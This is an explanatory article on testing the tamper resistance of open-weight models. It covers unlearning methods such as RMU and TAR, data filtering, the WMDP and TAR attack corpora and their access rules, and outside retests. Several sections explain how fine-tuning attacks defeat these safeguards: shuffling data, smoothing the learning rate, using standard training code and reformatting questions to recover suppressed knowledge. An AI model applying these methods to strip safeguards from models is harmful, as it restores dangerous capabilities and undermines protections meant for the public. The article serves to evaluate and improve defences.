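# Publishing hazardous attack corpora for tamper-resistance research

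## How tamper resistance is tested, and with what text

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and modify by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. Open release lowers costs for users and lets outside researchers study a model directly. However, the developer can't screen requests to copies people have already downloaded, or withdraw those copies if something goes wrong, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

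Any lasting protection has to be in the model's parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. Researchers call fine-tuning that aims to remove a safeguard or restore a suppressed capability a fine-tuning attack, and they call a protection tamper-resistant if it survives such attacks up to a stated amount of effort. They test this by mounting the attack themselves. This requires an attack corpus, the text on which the model trains during the attack, and in biology and cybersecurity the obvious choice is text from the dangerous field itself. Other researchers want the corpus so that they can check the result, but a real attacker could also use it.

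### Suppressing the knowledge

Developers can train a model on everything and then train the hazardous knowledge away, which is called unlearning, or they can remove the relevant documents before training begins.

Unlearning takes two bodies of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge the developer wants gone, and the retain set is harmless text that protects the model's other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called RMU that uses both. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces activations, lists of numbers on which the later layers work. RMU adjusts the parameters to minimize

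*L* = *L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

The forget term is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the forget set and a fixed, scaled-up random vector. Training the model to reduce this term causes its later layers to receive noise whenever such text appears. The retain term is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones on harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell by half.

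Li and colleagues designed the unlearning method RMU for models that stay on a company's servers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, it regained the lost performance. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods of the time.

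Filtering has held up longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that touched on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the unlearned models they tested. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. Filtering also requires hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of warning terms from an existing biology forget set.

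### Running the attack

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each next token in a small group of passages, called a batch, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Each adjustment is called a training step, and a full pass through the corpus is called an epoch.

Testers usually state the attacker's budget in steps, which can mislead because the amount of text per step and the size of the corpus both vary. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues ran to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or some 30,000 tokens a step. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used 500 steps as its standard, mostly with batches of 64 passages. At that batch size, an attack uses 32,000 passages, enough to go through the smallest of the paper's biology corpora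 (7,558 passages) more than four times but to cover only about a twentieth of the largest (598,933).

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, a method that simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions on hazardous text stay close to random even after an attack. To test it, they ran 26 different attacks on a biology safeguard in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the results with those for RMU and for no defense.

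| Safeguard | Hazardous biology score before attack | Average score after attack | General knowledge score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Before the attacks, RMU and TAR look about equally good. The difference appears only in post-attack accuracy, the model's score on the hazardous-knowledge test after the fine-tuning. TAR's resistance also comes with a loss of nearly 13 points in general knowledge.

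Of the 26 attacks, 24 used text from collections that had also served in building the safeguard. The other two used a held-out corpus, which is attack text that the makers of a safeguard did not use in building it. There was no such check for chemistry and cybersecurity, because Tamirisa and colleagues could not obtain held-out text of equal quality. A corpus is held out only in relation to a particular safeguard, regardless of what it contains. For example, the held-out biology text that Tamirisa and colleagues used was the forget set that Li and colleagues had used to install RMU.

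### Measuring what came back

The scores above come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published with accompanying corpora. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions, the number given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, so early results come from a somewhat different test.

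In the ready-made version of *WMDP* in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, the model answers each question with one of four letters, and its score is the share it gets right. Li and colleagues instead counted the letter the model rated most probable as its answer. With either method, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so a perfect safeguard would leave the model near 25%, not near zero. A model that can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, a model that scores 40% can answer only a fifth of the questions. Guessing scores also vary by chance. They will usually fall within two and a half points of 25% on the biology questions, but the margin is over four points on the much shorter chemistry set.

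The questions are proxies because a public list of dangerous ones would help an attacker. Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls. They assume that a model unable to answer the proxy questions will also fail on the dangerous ones. The Center for AI Safety provides some support for this assumption, reporting that unlearning the public material also removed the knowledge behind the hazardous questions left out of the public set.

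A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues add that a model may have memorized facts from the open-access papers behind many of the biology questions. Multiple choice also lets a model find the right answer by shortcuts, so O'Brien and colleagues made a shortcut-resistant subset of the biology questions and a fill-in-the-blank version.

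### Why a result needs its corpus

A single test result can be written as a function of five inputs:

post-attack accuracy = *f*(model, corpus, budget, settings, questions)

The settings include the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), the algorithm that computes the steps, whether the attack alters all the parameters or trains a small add-on, and the order of the passages. They can change the result considerably. TAR, for example, held up less well against add-on training and against some learning rates that it had not been trained against. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model, and kept the most harmful outcome that left the model's general ability largely intact. They tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different safeguard from lacking the knowledge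 to answer them. Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack.

The choice of corpus can also change the result of a test. In an invented example, a model scores 70% on a set of biology questions before unlearning and 27% after it. Its developer says the safeguard survives 500 steps of fine-tuning, meaning that accuracy stays below 35% after the attack. One tester fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on corpus A, the developer's own forget set, and it scores 30%, so the safeguard passes. A second tester uses the same model, budget, settings and questions but fine-tunes on corpus B, another collection on the same topics. The model now scores 58%, and the safeguard fails. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean the model can answer about 7% of the questions after the first attack and 44% after the second.

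Both testers are correct, because "It survived 500 steps" is true with corpus A and false with corpus B. A reader who does not know which corpus was used cannot judge whether the claim would hold against an attacker, who will choose the text that works.

The reason for the gap also matters. The unlearning may have disrupted the model's handling of text that resembles A and little else. Or B may state many of the answers outright, so that the model learned them from B and would have done so whatever the safeguard. A control that could separate these explanations requires corpus B, because it involves using the same text to fine-tune a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model also reached 58%, the answers came from B.

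A developer's claim usually covers more than one value of *f*. The claim that a safeguard withstands 500 steps means that the score stays low for every corpus and setting an attacker might try within that budget. Testers can only try a sample of these, so the highest score they find is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Even a long run of passes therefore cannot fully prove the claim, though one clear failure refutes it.

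### Rerunning a test and testing the claim afresh

Outsiders can check a published result in two ways. They can rerun the test with all five inputs unchanged and see whether they get the same number. This catches errors in code and reporting, but it requires the original corpus. They can also test the same claim, such as "this safeguard withstands 500 steps of biology text", with their own corpus, which is closer to what an attacker would do. This second check requires suitable text but not the original corpus. If its result differs from the published one, nobody can be sure why until someone has also tried the original corpus.

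TAR shows the value of repeating a test closely. Qi and colleagues found that its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with how the passages were shuffled. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a fault in the data-loading software, which had overridden their random settings, so every order used in their tests had also occurred in training. After they corrected the fault, resistance was consistent up to 500 steps and erratic beyond that. Checking the effect of shuffling in this way requires the original corpus. Tamirisa and colleagues used a private corpus for their chemistry safeguard, so outsiders can run new tests of that claim but cannot repeat the original one.

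Second-party tests, run by people who did not build the safeguard, tend to be harsher than the makers' own. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that makers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Attacks and measures differ between studies, so the makers' figures may have been right for their own tests even though they did not hold in others. Most leading open-weight models have no such figure to check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only one known to have come with results from pre-release fine-tuning attacks.

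### Four positions on the text

Researchers who run these tests have to decide what to do with the corpus afterwards. Supporters of open release would publish it with the results, so that anyone can rerun the test and look for its weak points. Those who would withhold it regard the text as an information hazard, true information that does harm by spreading, and accept that the results would be checked less. Others would share it on request with researchers whose identity and purpose have been reviewed. Still others would keep the original out of circulation and publish a description of it or a proxy corpus of less dangerous text.

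Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for secrecy is weaker if a published corpus would give an attacker little beyond what a search engine already provides. And if the exact text doesn't affect whether safeguards pass or fail, a harmless substitute might work nearly as well as the original.

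## Which attack corpora are public, gated or private

Researchers have published some attack corpora, shared others only on request, and kept at least one private. Their choices differ more by field than by research group. In the best-documented tests, the cybersecurity text comes from public web pages, the most hazardous biology text is available on request, and the chemistry text is unavailable outside the project.

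The table covers the corpora from WMDP and TAR, along with the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from their models' training data.

| Corpus | Field | Source | Size | Who used it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology forget set | Biology | Research papers on PubMed | About 24,500 papers | Li and colleagues; Tamirisa and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | Gated, by request |
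| WMDP cybersecurity forget set | Cybersecurity | Passages from GitHub | About 1,000 rows | Li and colleagues | Open |
| WMDP auxiliary sets | Economics, law, physics | Openly licensed textbooks | About 8,900 rows | Li and colleagues; Tamirisa and colleagues | Open |
| TAR Pile set | Biology | The Pile, a public collection of training text | 7,558 passages | Tamirisa and colleagues | Probably open |
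| TAR Camel set | Biology | AI-written questions and answers | 54,258 passages | Tamirisa and colleagues | Original open; TAR's version unclear |
| TAR contest write-ups | Cybersecurity | Posts on the website CTFtime | Just over 18,000 write-ups | Tamirisa and colleagues | Originals open; TAR's version unclear |
| TAR chemistry set | Chemistry | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tamirisa and colleagues | Private |
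| Documents removed by filtering | Biology | General training text | About 8% of documents in the main training phase | O'Brien and colleagues, who did not attack with them | Withheld |

The corpora's sizes are hard to compare because a row can be a whole paper or a short passage. Tamirisa and colleagues cut the WMDP biology forget set into 598,933 passages of about 188 words each. The total is roughly 113 million words, or 4,600 words a paper, which suggests that the set holds full articles and not just abstracts. The Camel set, cut the same way, has about 10 million words.

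### The WMDP corpora

Li and colleagues took the biology forget set from PubMed, a US government index of biomedical research. The set includes the papers the question writers used. All of its papers were already in circulation, so it contains no new discoveries, but it saves a reader from picking out the relevant papers from the many millions on PubMed.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization where several of the WMDP authors worked, has handled requests for the set. Its request form, which was online in November 2025, required applicants to name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the text on. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also lists the set on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. Owners can make users accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading, so a listing there does not guarantee open access. CAIS's collection page, *WMDP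 Benchmark*, gives the set's size and says it was last updated on May 29, 2025, but lists no terms. The safest assumption is that the restrictions on SecureBio's form still apply.

The cybersecurity forget set has the same update date. The collection page doesn't show what changed in either set. The update may have affected only the description, but someone who reruns a 2024 experiment with today's files can't be certain of using the same text.

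People still download the biology set despite the gating. In mid-2026, the CAIS page showed 565 downloads of it, 192 of the cybersecurity forget set and about 25,700 of the multiple-choice questions. These figures are weak evidence of demand in either field, because they count downloads rather than people and a combined collection of WMDP corpora had another 1,900. They suggest, though, that far more people run the multiple-choice test than work with the corpora.

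Li and colleagues withheld the 122 sensitive biology questions they had dropped from the benchmark and used them as a private test. They did publish two harmless retain sets for other researchers, one of general biology papers and one of ordinary computing text, which they had set aside after finding that unlearning worked better with Wikipedia articles.

For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub, had a language model rate them, and kept only those with the most technical detail on offensive methods. They released this set openly but gated the biology set. The open release is a little surprising, because a passage that passed the filter is closer to a set of instructions than most research papers are. Their reason for treating the two sets differently can't have been that the cybersecurity text was too vague to use.

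WMDP has no forget set for chemistry, and the project's code page lists only biology and cybersecurity corpora. In the paper, Li and colleagues say they were unsure whether the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities; they do not cite secrecy. They therefore used the chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge and did not try to remove it.

They also released forget sets for economics, law and physics, so that researchers could practice unlearning on subjects where a leak would do no harm. The text comes from textbooks whose Creative Commons licenses permit reuse. Tamirisa and colleagues used the economics text to check that people could still adapt a protected model for ordinary purposes. Two passes of training on it raised their biology-protected model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology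 score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### What TAR used and what its authors released

The three biology corpora in the TAR experiments differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Tamirisa and colleagues built one by having a language model sort 49,984 passages from the Pile by whether they were about cell biology. The 7,558 passages about cell biology became a forget set, and the other 42,426 became a retain set. Cell biology is a standard university subject, so this forget set is a proxy for hazardous knowledge that contains little of it. The Camel set consists of general biology problems and answers written by a language model. Only the WMDP papers, which served as the held-out corpus, were collected by people looking for hazardous material.

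Of the 26 fine-tuning attacks used to evaluate TAR's biology safeguard, 22 used the Pile forget set, alone or with harmless text, and two used only harmless text. Someone who had both sets drawn from the Pile could therefore rerun these 24 attacks without asking SecureBio for anything. The other two, the held-out attacks, need the gated papers. The Camel set appeared in the simulated attacks during TAR's training but in none of the 26. Gating thus affects a small part of the evaluation, but that part is the most relevant to a real attacker, who would not be limited to the developer's text.

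For cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used slightly more than 18,000 write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles and often publish their solutions. They took the write-ups from CTFtime, a website that archives them. Anyone can read the originals, but web pages change and disappear, so a new copy of the archive would not exactly match the text used in the experiments.

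The paper describes the chemistry set only as a private dataset of hazardous chemical security text. It doesn't give the dataset's size or source, or explain why it is private. Of the 24 attacks on the chemistry safeguard, 22 relied on this dataset. Outsiders can repeat the other two, which used harmless text, but these are a weak test of whether the safeguard keeps hazardous chemistry knowledge from attackers.

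It is less clear which datasets the TAR team published. Tamirisa and colleagues write on their code page that they have released models and datasets, and they link to a Hugging Face collection described as seven models and datasets from the paper. Neither the code page nor the collection's description names the datasets. The code includes ready-made scripts for the biology and cybersecurity safeguards but none for chemistry, which fits the paper's description of the chemistry text as private.

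There is better evidence for the Pile set. In *Dataset Card for Filter-Bio*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a biology forget set under a license that lets anyone reuse it, and note that they modified it from "pile-bio", the name Tamirisa and colleagues use for their set. Zhu and colleagues do not credit TAR on the card, but they probably started from the TAR data, which was probably available to outsiders by 2025. No similar evidence exists for the processed Camel text or the contest write-ups. The original material for both is public, so anyone can obtain similar text, but exact replication remains uncertain.

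The TAR project also shows how hard it is to keep hazardous and harmless biology apart. After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that Magpie-Align, a public, general-purpose dataset of instructions and answers that they had used as harmless text, contained a significant amount of forget-set content. This had left the protected model vulnerable to certain prompts. They cleaned the dataset, retrained the model and, in October 2024, asked other researchers to use the new version.

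### Filtered documents and other attack data

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, code and training mix, but withheld the documents their filters had removed. These documents differ from an attack corpus in purpose and content. A filter that removes 8% of general training text must be catching a lot of harmless material, because dangerous biology is a far smaller share of what people write. Even so, publishing the documents would give an attacker the text that the filtered models weren't trained on.

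O'Brien and colleagues used biology papers supplied with WMDP for their attacks. An outside team can download the filtered models immediately but has to request the papers through SecureBio's form before it can repeat the attacks. The form now affects tests of two quite different safeguards, TAR and pretraining filters, which come from different groups.

Tests of refusal need much less specialist text. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a refusal safeguard, they trained the model for ten epochs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The attack only has to make the model willing to comply, and examples from almost any subject can do that. TamperBench also measures refusal, so it does little to fill the gaps in biology and chemistry. OpenAI used biology training in its attacks on gpt-oss but did not release the data.

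The attack data for some models is genetic sequences rather than text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test on Evo2-7B, a model trained on genetic sequences. The model's developers had filtered out data on viruses that infect humans. When researchers fine-tuned it on a small dataset of related viruses, it quickly regained some of the capability it had lost to filtering. The data to publish or withhold in such a test is a selection of genomes, so a rule written for documents may not fit it well.

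### Why the fields differ

Neither Li and colleagues' description of the corpora nor SecureBio's form includes a reason for gating the biology papers. The best clue is how Li and colleagues handled the questions. Only the biology and chemistry questions had an extra expert review, because the experts they consulted were mostly worried about sensitive information in those two fields. In biology, Li and colleagues also decided they could not publicly list every area of dual-use research, and they left out further detail on how someone might release a dangerous pathogen. They report no comparable omissions in cybersecurity. Applying the same judgment to the corpora would explain why they restricted the biology corpus and made the cybersecurity one public.

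Their account of the threats supports the same conclusion. In biology they were mainly concerned with agents that could cause a pandemic. In cybersecurity they warned that removing dangerous knowledge from models might hurt defenders as much as attackers, because both need to understand the same techniques. Security specialists have also long published attacks so that others can learn from them, and the contest write-ups come from that practice, so releasing another thousand passages from GitHub changes little. Biologists publish openly too, but expert selections of papers relevant to weapons are much less common.

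Copyright is another possible explanation. Many papers on PubMed are free to read but not to republish, so SecureBio's ban on redistribution would make sense for legal as well as safety reasons. Li and colleagues paid attention to licenses when they chose their economics, law and physics textbooks. But much of the writing on GitHub is also under copyright, and they released those passages without a request form. Copyright may have contributed to the decision on biology, but it doesn't easily explain why the two fields were treated differently.

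In chemistry, WMDP provides no forget set, citing doubts that unlearning the subject was worth the loss of general knowledge, while TAR has one but withholds it. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to chemistry, the model's general knowledge score fell only from 68.2% to 67.6%. However, that score leaves out the exam subjects closest to the hazardous field, where any damage would probably be greatest, so the small drop is less reassuring than it looks. With TAR, the score fell to 56.5%. The original concern may therefore have been exaggerated for RMU but justified for stronger protection. Without a shared chemistry corpus, other researchers can't check either figure closely.

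The pattern is not a settled norm, because much of the record goes back to a few decisions that an overlapping group of people made in 2024. Seven of the TAR paper's fifteen authors had also worked on WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues took their attack text from the same source. A different group might have published the biology papers or restricted the material from GitHub, and later projects might then have followed that example.

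In biology, researchers testing a safeguard must request access to the main hazardous corpus, but several teams have used it, so results can be compared once access is granted. In cybersecurity, text is openly available, but good held-out text is still hard to find. The WMDP forget set was already public when Tamirisa and colleagues looked for held-out text, and they do not explain why it was unsuitable. It may have been too small, because a 500-step attack with batches of 64 rows would go through its 1,000 rows 32 times. In chemistry, each team has to find its own text, which makes results hard to compare.

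## The case for open release

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues complained that governments and AI companies kept their tests for hazardous knowledge private, which prevented others from researching ways to reduce the risk. They published their own questions but restricted access to the biology papers. Their objection to private tests doesn't imply that they would want everyone to have the attack text.

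Later advocates of openness have also stopped short of asking anyone to publish hazardous text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by 22 researchers, calls for open research, evaluations, reporting and documentation as well as open weights. It also credits projects that released their methods for curating training data. Hossain and colleagues published their testing toolkit and invited others to add to it. A case for publishing hazardous text has to show that these researchers' general reasons for openness apply to it too.

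The best reason for open release is that it lets outsiders test a developer's claim that a safeguard resists tampering. A developer can try only a few of the attacks that the claim covers, and often chooses them while building the safeguard, so the safeguard is most likely to resist those attacks. Even an honest developer can therefore be wrong. Outsiders bring different software, different habits and a motive to find failures. If they can't run the attacks, a lack of reported failures may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

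Computer security offers some support for open release. For a decade, researchers have published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Other researchers have repeatedly broken these defenses, including some that had passed review at leading conferences, by making small changes to the attack. Tamper resistance is a younger field, but its record so far looks similar.

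### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

The most detailed evidence comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2024). They retested TAR's biology safeguard and RepNoise, using the models, code and data that the safeguards' makers had released. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes a model's activations toward random noise when it processes harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues had reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

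The RepNoise code presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to turn on shuffling. They left everything else alone and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Some of the other runs matched the published figures, so the result Rosati and colleagues reported was real, but an attacker could do much better by trying a few more times.

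TAR failed in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks recovered nothing and that a third raised the model's hazardous biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the model scored above 60% in the best run of each. It had scored about 71% before protection.

They then replaced the makers' training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable against both safeguards, and the protected RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the unprotected one. A likely reason is that many people have used and corrected the standard program, while a research team writes its own code for one project and may not notice that it weakens the attack. An attacker would probably use the standard program.

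The change of settings was more revealing because it suggested how TAR worked. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first few training steps changed the parameters by extremely large amounts, which seems to have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later. Training then went smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost score. If they are right about the cause, TAR depended partly on attackers starting too abruptly, a mistake that people who regularly train models know how to avoid.

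The last change required no fine-tuning. The first released version of TAR scored 24% on the biology questions in the standard format, about what a model that knew nothing would score. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses, and had people or GPT-4o identify the chosen answer in the model's full reply. The score rose above 45%. Adding only the usual beginning-of-text marker raised it from 24% to about 40%. Much of the knowledge was still in the model, but the standard test had not detected it.

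The second version of TAR, trained on cleaned data, no longer failed when the question format changed, but it often produced gibberish when asked simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues also ran a wider range of tests on both versions than Tamirisa and colleagues had.

| Test | Unprotected model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
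| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The ten-point loss on MMLU was roughly what Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but it would not lead a reader to expect the near-total collapse in mathematics. Both versions of TAR also answered harmful requests outside biology more often than the original model did. A developer deciding whether to use TAR would want to know all this, and it became known because anyone could download the protected models.

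The retest also revealed an overlap between RepNoise's test data and the data used for training and attack, which nobody could have found from a description of the data alone. All of the examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the training and attack data. They put together new sets that did not overlap, with 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models after the attack. The overlap therefore doesn't explain why the safeguard failed, but it does mean that the original test measured something narrower than it appeared to.

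### How TAR's claim changed

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the later version, they report 26 attacks and claim resistance to hundreds of steps, with 500 as the standard. The retest probably accounts for much of this tenfold reduction in steps, because it led them to the shuffling fault in their software.

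The number of attacks was never very informative. Of the original 28, 20 were versions of the same attack on the same text from the Pile, with different settings. Only two trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, and both broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this, but their main result was an average over all 28, in which two failures carry little weight. An attacker who can read the paper will choose one of the two attacks that worked, not a method at random, so the average is a poor measure of how well the safeguard would hold up.

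A narrower claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, even though everyone understands that the safe can still be opened. TAR's revised claim is closer to this than the original was, partly because of outside testing.

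Qi and colleagues contacted the makers of both safeguards to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly, and at the request of TAR's makers, they used its second version for most of their tests. But they didn't need anyone's approval to begin. This is an important part of the case for open release, because the people with the most to lose from a critical test are often the ones who would have to approve it.

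### Longer attacks and more models

An attacker can also train for longer, which requires no skill. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defenses and argued that each protects against a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the parameters or stops after a short attack. An attacker decides how much to train only once the defender has settled on a method and released the model.

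To test this, they applied six of the defenses to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on protected models. They then used StrongREJECT, an automated grader, to score from 0 to 1 how useful the answers were for the harmful request.

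All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. That count slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. The results for Llama-3.1 are more persuasive. At the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference after three epochs. The six protected versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528.

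The one clear exception was VAA, a defense that gives more attention to the safety examples a model handles worst. It kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. However, the protected model's accuracy on general questions was 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected model. In some other runs the model became more harmful but less capable, so the harmfulness score overstates what the attacker gained. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, and more runs might have produced worse failures, given how much the order of the examples mattered for RepNoise and TAR.

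Zloczower and colleagues also rebuilt the defenses, using the original code where they could, so some failures may be due to the rebuilding. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP measures, but they retrained it to suppress harmful answers from BeaverTails. This let them compare all six defenses without any hazardous biology text, but it left the original claim about biology untested.

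Hossain and colleagues covered more models and a greater variety of attacks in *TamperBench*. Eight of its nine attacks use fine-tuning, two of those with harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's activations while it runs. They counted a result only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Even so, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale in the worst case. Some already scored high before any attack, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.64. Smaller trials on two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave no sign that size makes a model more resistant, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93.

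The defenses did better when the attacker was weak. In one trial, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, it reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster did not hold against a full-strength attack, but it might still protect against careless fine-tuning by ordinary users.

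These scores measure willingness to help, not ability. The grader gives credit for complying with a request and for being specific and convincing, but it does not check whether a technical answer is correct. A model that lacks the relevant biology might therefore score well for willingly discussing a pathogen, even if it got everything important wrong. Hossain and colleagues note that their toolkit could test safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance, but they did not use it for that. Their results are strong evidence that refusal does not survive tampering, but they provide little evidence about whether removed knowledge comes back.

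### The gap between makers and outside testers

*Open Technical Problems* is the source of a standard criticism of the field, which contrasts the thousands or tens of thousands of examples that developers report with the several hundred steps that outside tests support. Examples and steps are different units, but Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they cite the finding.

The difference matters because batch sizes vary. The 10,000 examples in the RepNoise test make 2,500 steps in batches of four, but would make about 156 in batches of 64. At 64 examples per batch, 500 steps use 32,000 examples, so a safeguard that lasts "several hundred steps" may have withstood as much text as one that lasts "tens of thousands of examples". The general finding is probably right in direction, since most defenses have done badly in outside tests, but it can't show how large the gap is. TAR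 provides a better comparison because both of its figures are in steps, 5,000 in the original claim and 500 in the revised one.

The outside tests are also less independent of one another than they look. Peter Henderson worked on both the retest of TAR and the review, and Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both the review and TamperBench. This overlap doesn't cast doubt on the measurements, which other people can repeat, but it means the review and the tests did not reach their shared conclusions independently.

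One outside test did look for recovered biology knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they multiplied two numbers:

resistance = (1 − hazardous biology accuracy) × general capability

The score is averaged over the whole attack, so a model scores high only if it remains both free of hazardous knowledge and useful for other things. Llama 3 8B with TAR came last, at 0.145, while a Llama 3.1 8B without special protection scored 0.316.

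TAR's low score reflects its poor general capability, which averaged just 0.144, rather than a recovery of the hazardous knowledge. The first factor averaged 0.917, which implies that the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would have earned about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The test confirms Qi and colleagues' finding that TAR severely damages a model, but it is weaker evidence of whether the biology safeguard survives.

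The attack was also fairly light. Dahlgren and Muhamed used batches of eight, so 500 steps covered 4,000 passages, an eighth of what Tamirisa and colleagues used in a standard attack with the same number of steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed asked 100 biology questions in each test, which leaves a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points for a model that is guessing. A team with a larger budget could get more conclusive results by running a heavier attack and asking more questions.

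### Which checks needed hazardous text

All of this supports openness of some kind. Whether it supports publishing a hazardous corpus depends on what the testers actually used.

| Check | What the testers used | Gated hazardous text |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues on RepNoise | Protected model, code, BeaverTails | None |
| Qi and colleagues on TAR, with fine-tuning | Protected model, code, text from the Pile | None |
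| Qi and colleagues on TAR, with a new question format | Protected model, WMDP questions | None |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Open models, defense code, BeaverTails | None |
| Hossain and colleagues | Open and protected models, harmful conversations, harmless data | None |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Open and protected models, text from the Pile, Camel set, WMDP biology forget set | In at least one of four attacks |

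BeaverTails contains answers that are harmful in the ordinary sense, but it was already public and is not a collection of specialist papers on dangerous biology. The text from the Pile is standard cell biology, and Qi and colleagues recovered much of the score that TAR had removed even with the harmless part of that data. The most damaging findings about RepNoise and TAR therefore came from open models, code and questions, and from text of little use to someone planning a biological attack. On this evidence, a developer who releases the models, code and questions has already made most of the important checks possible.

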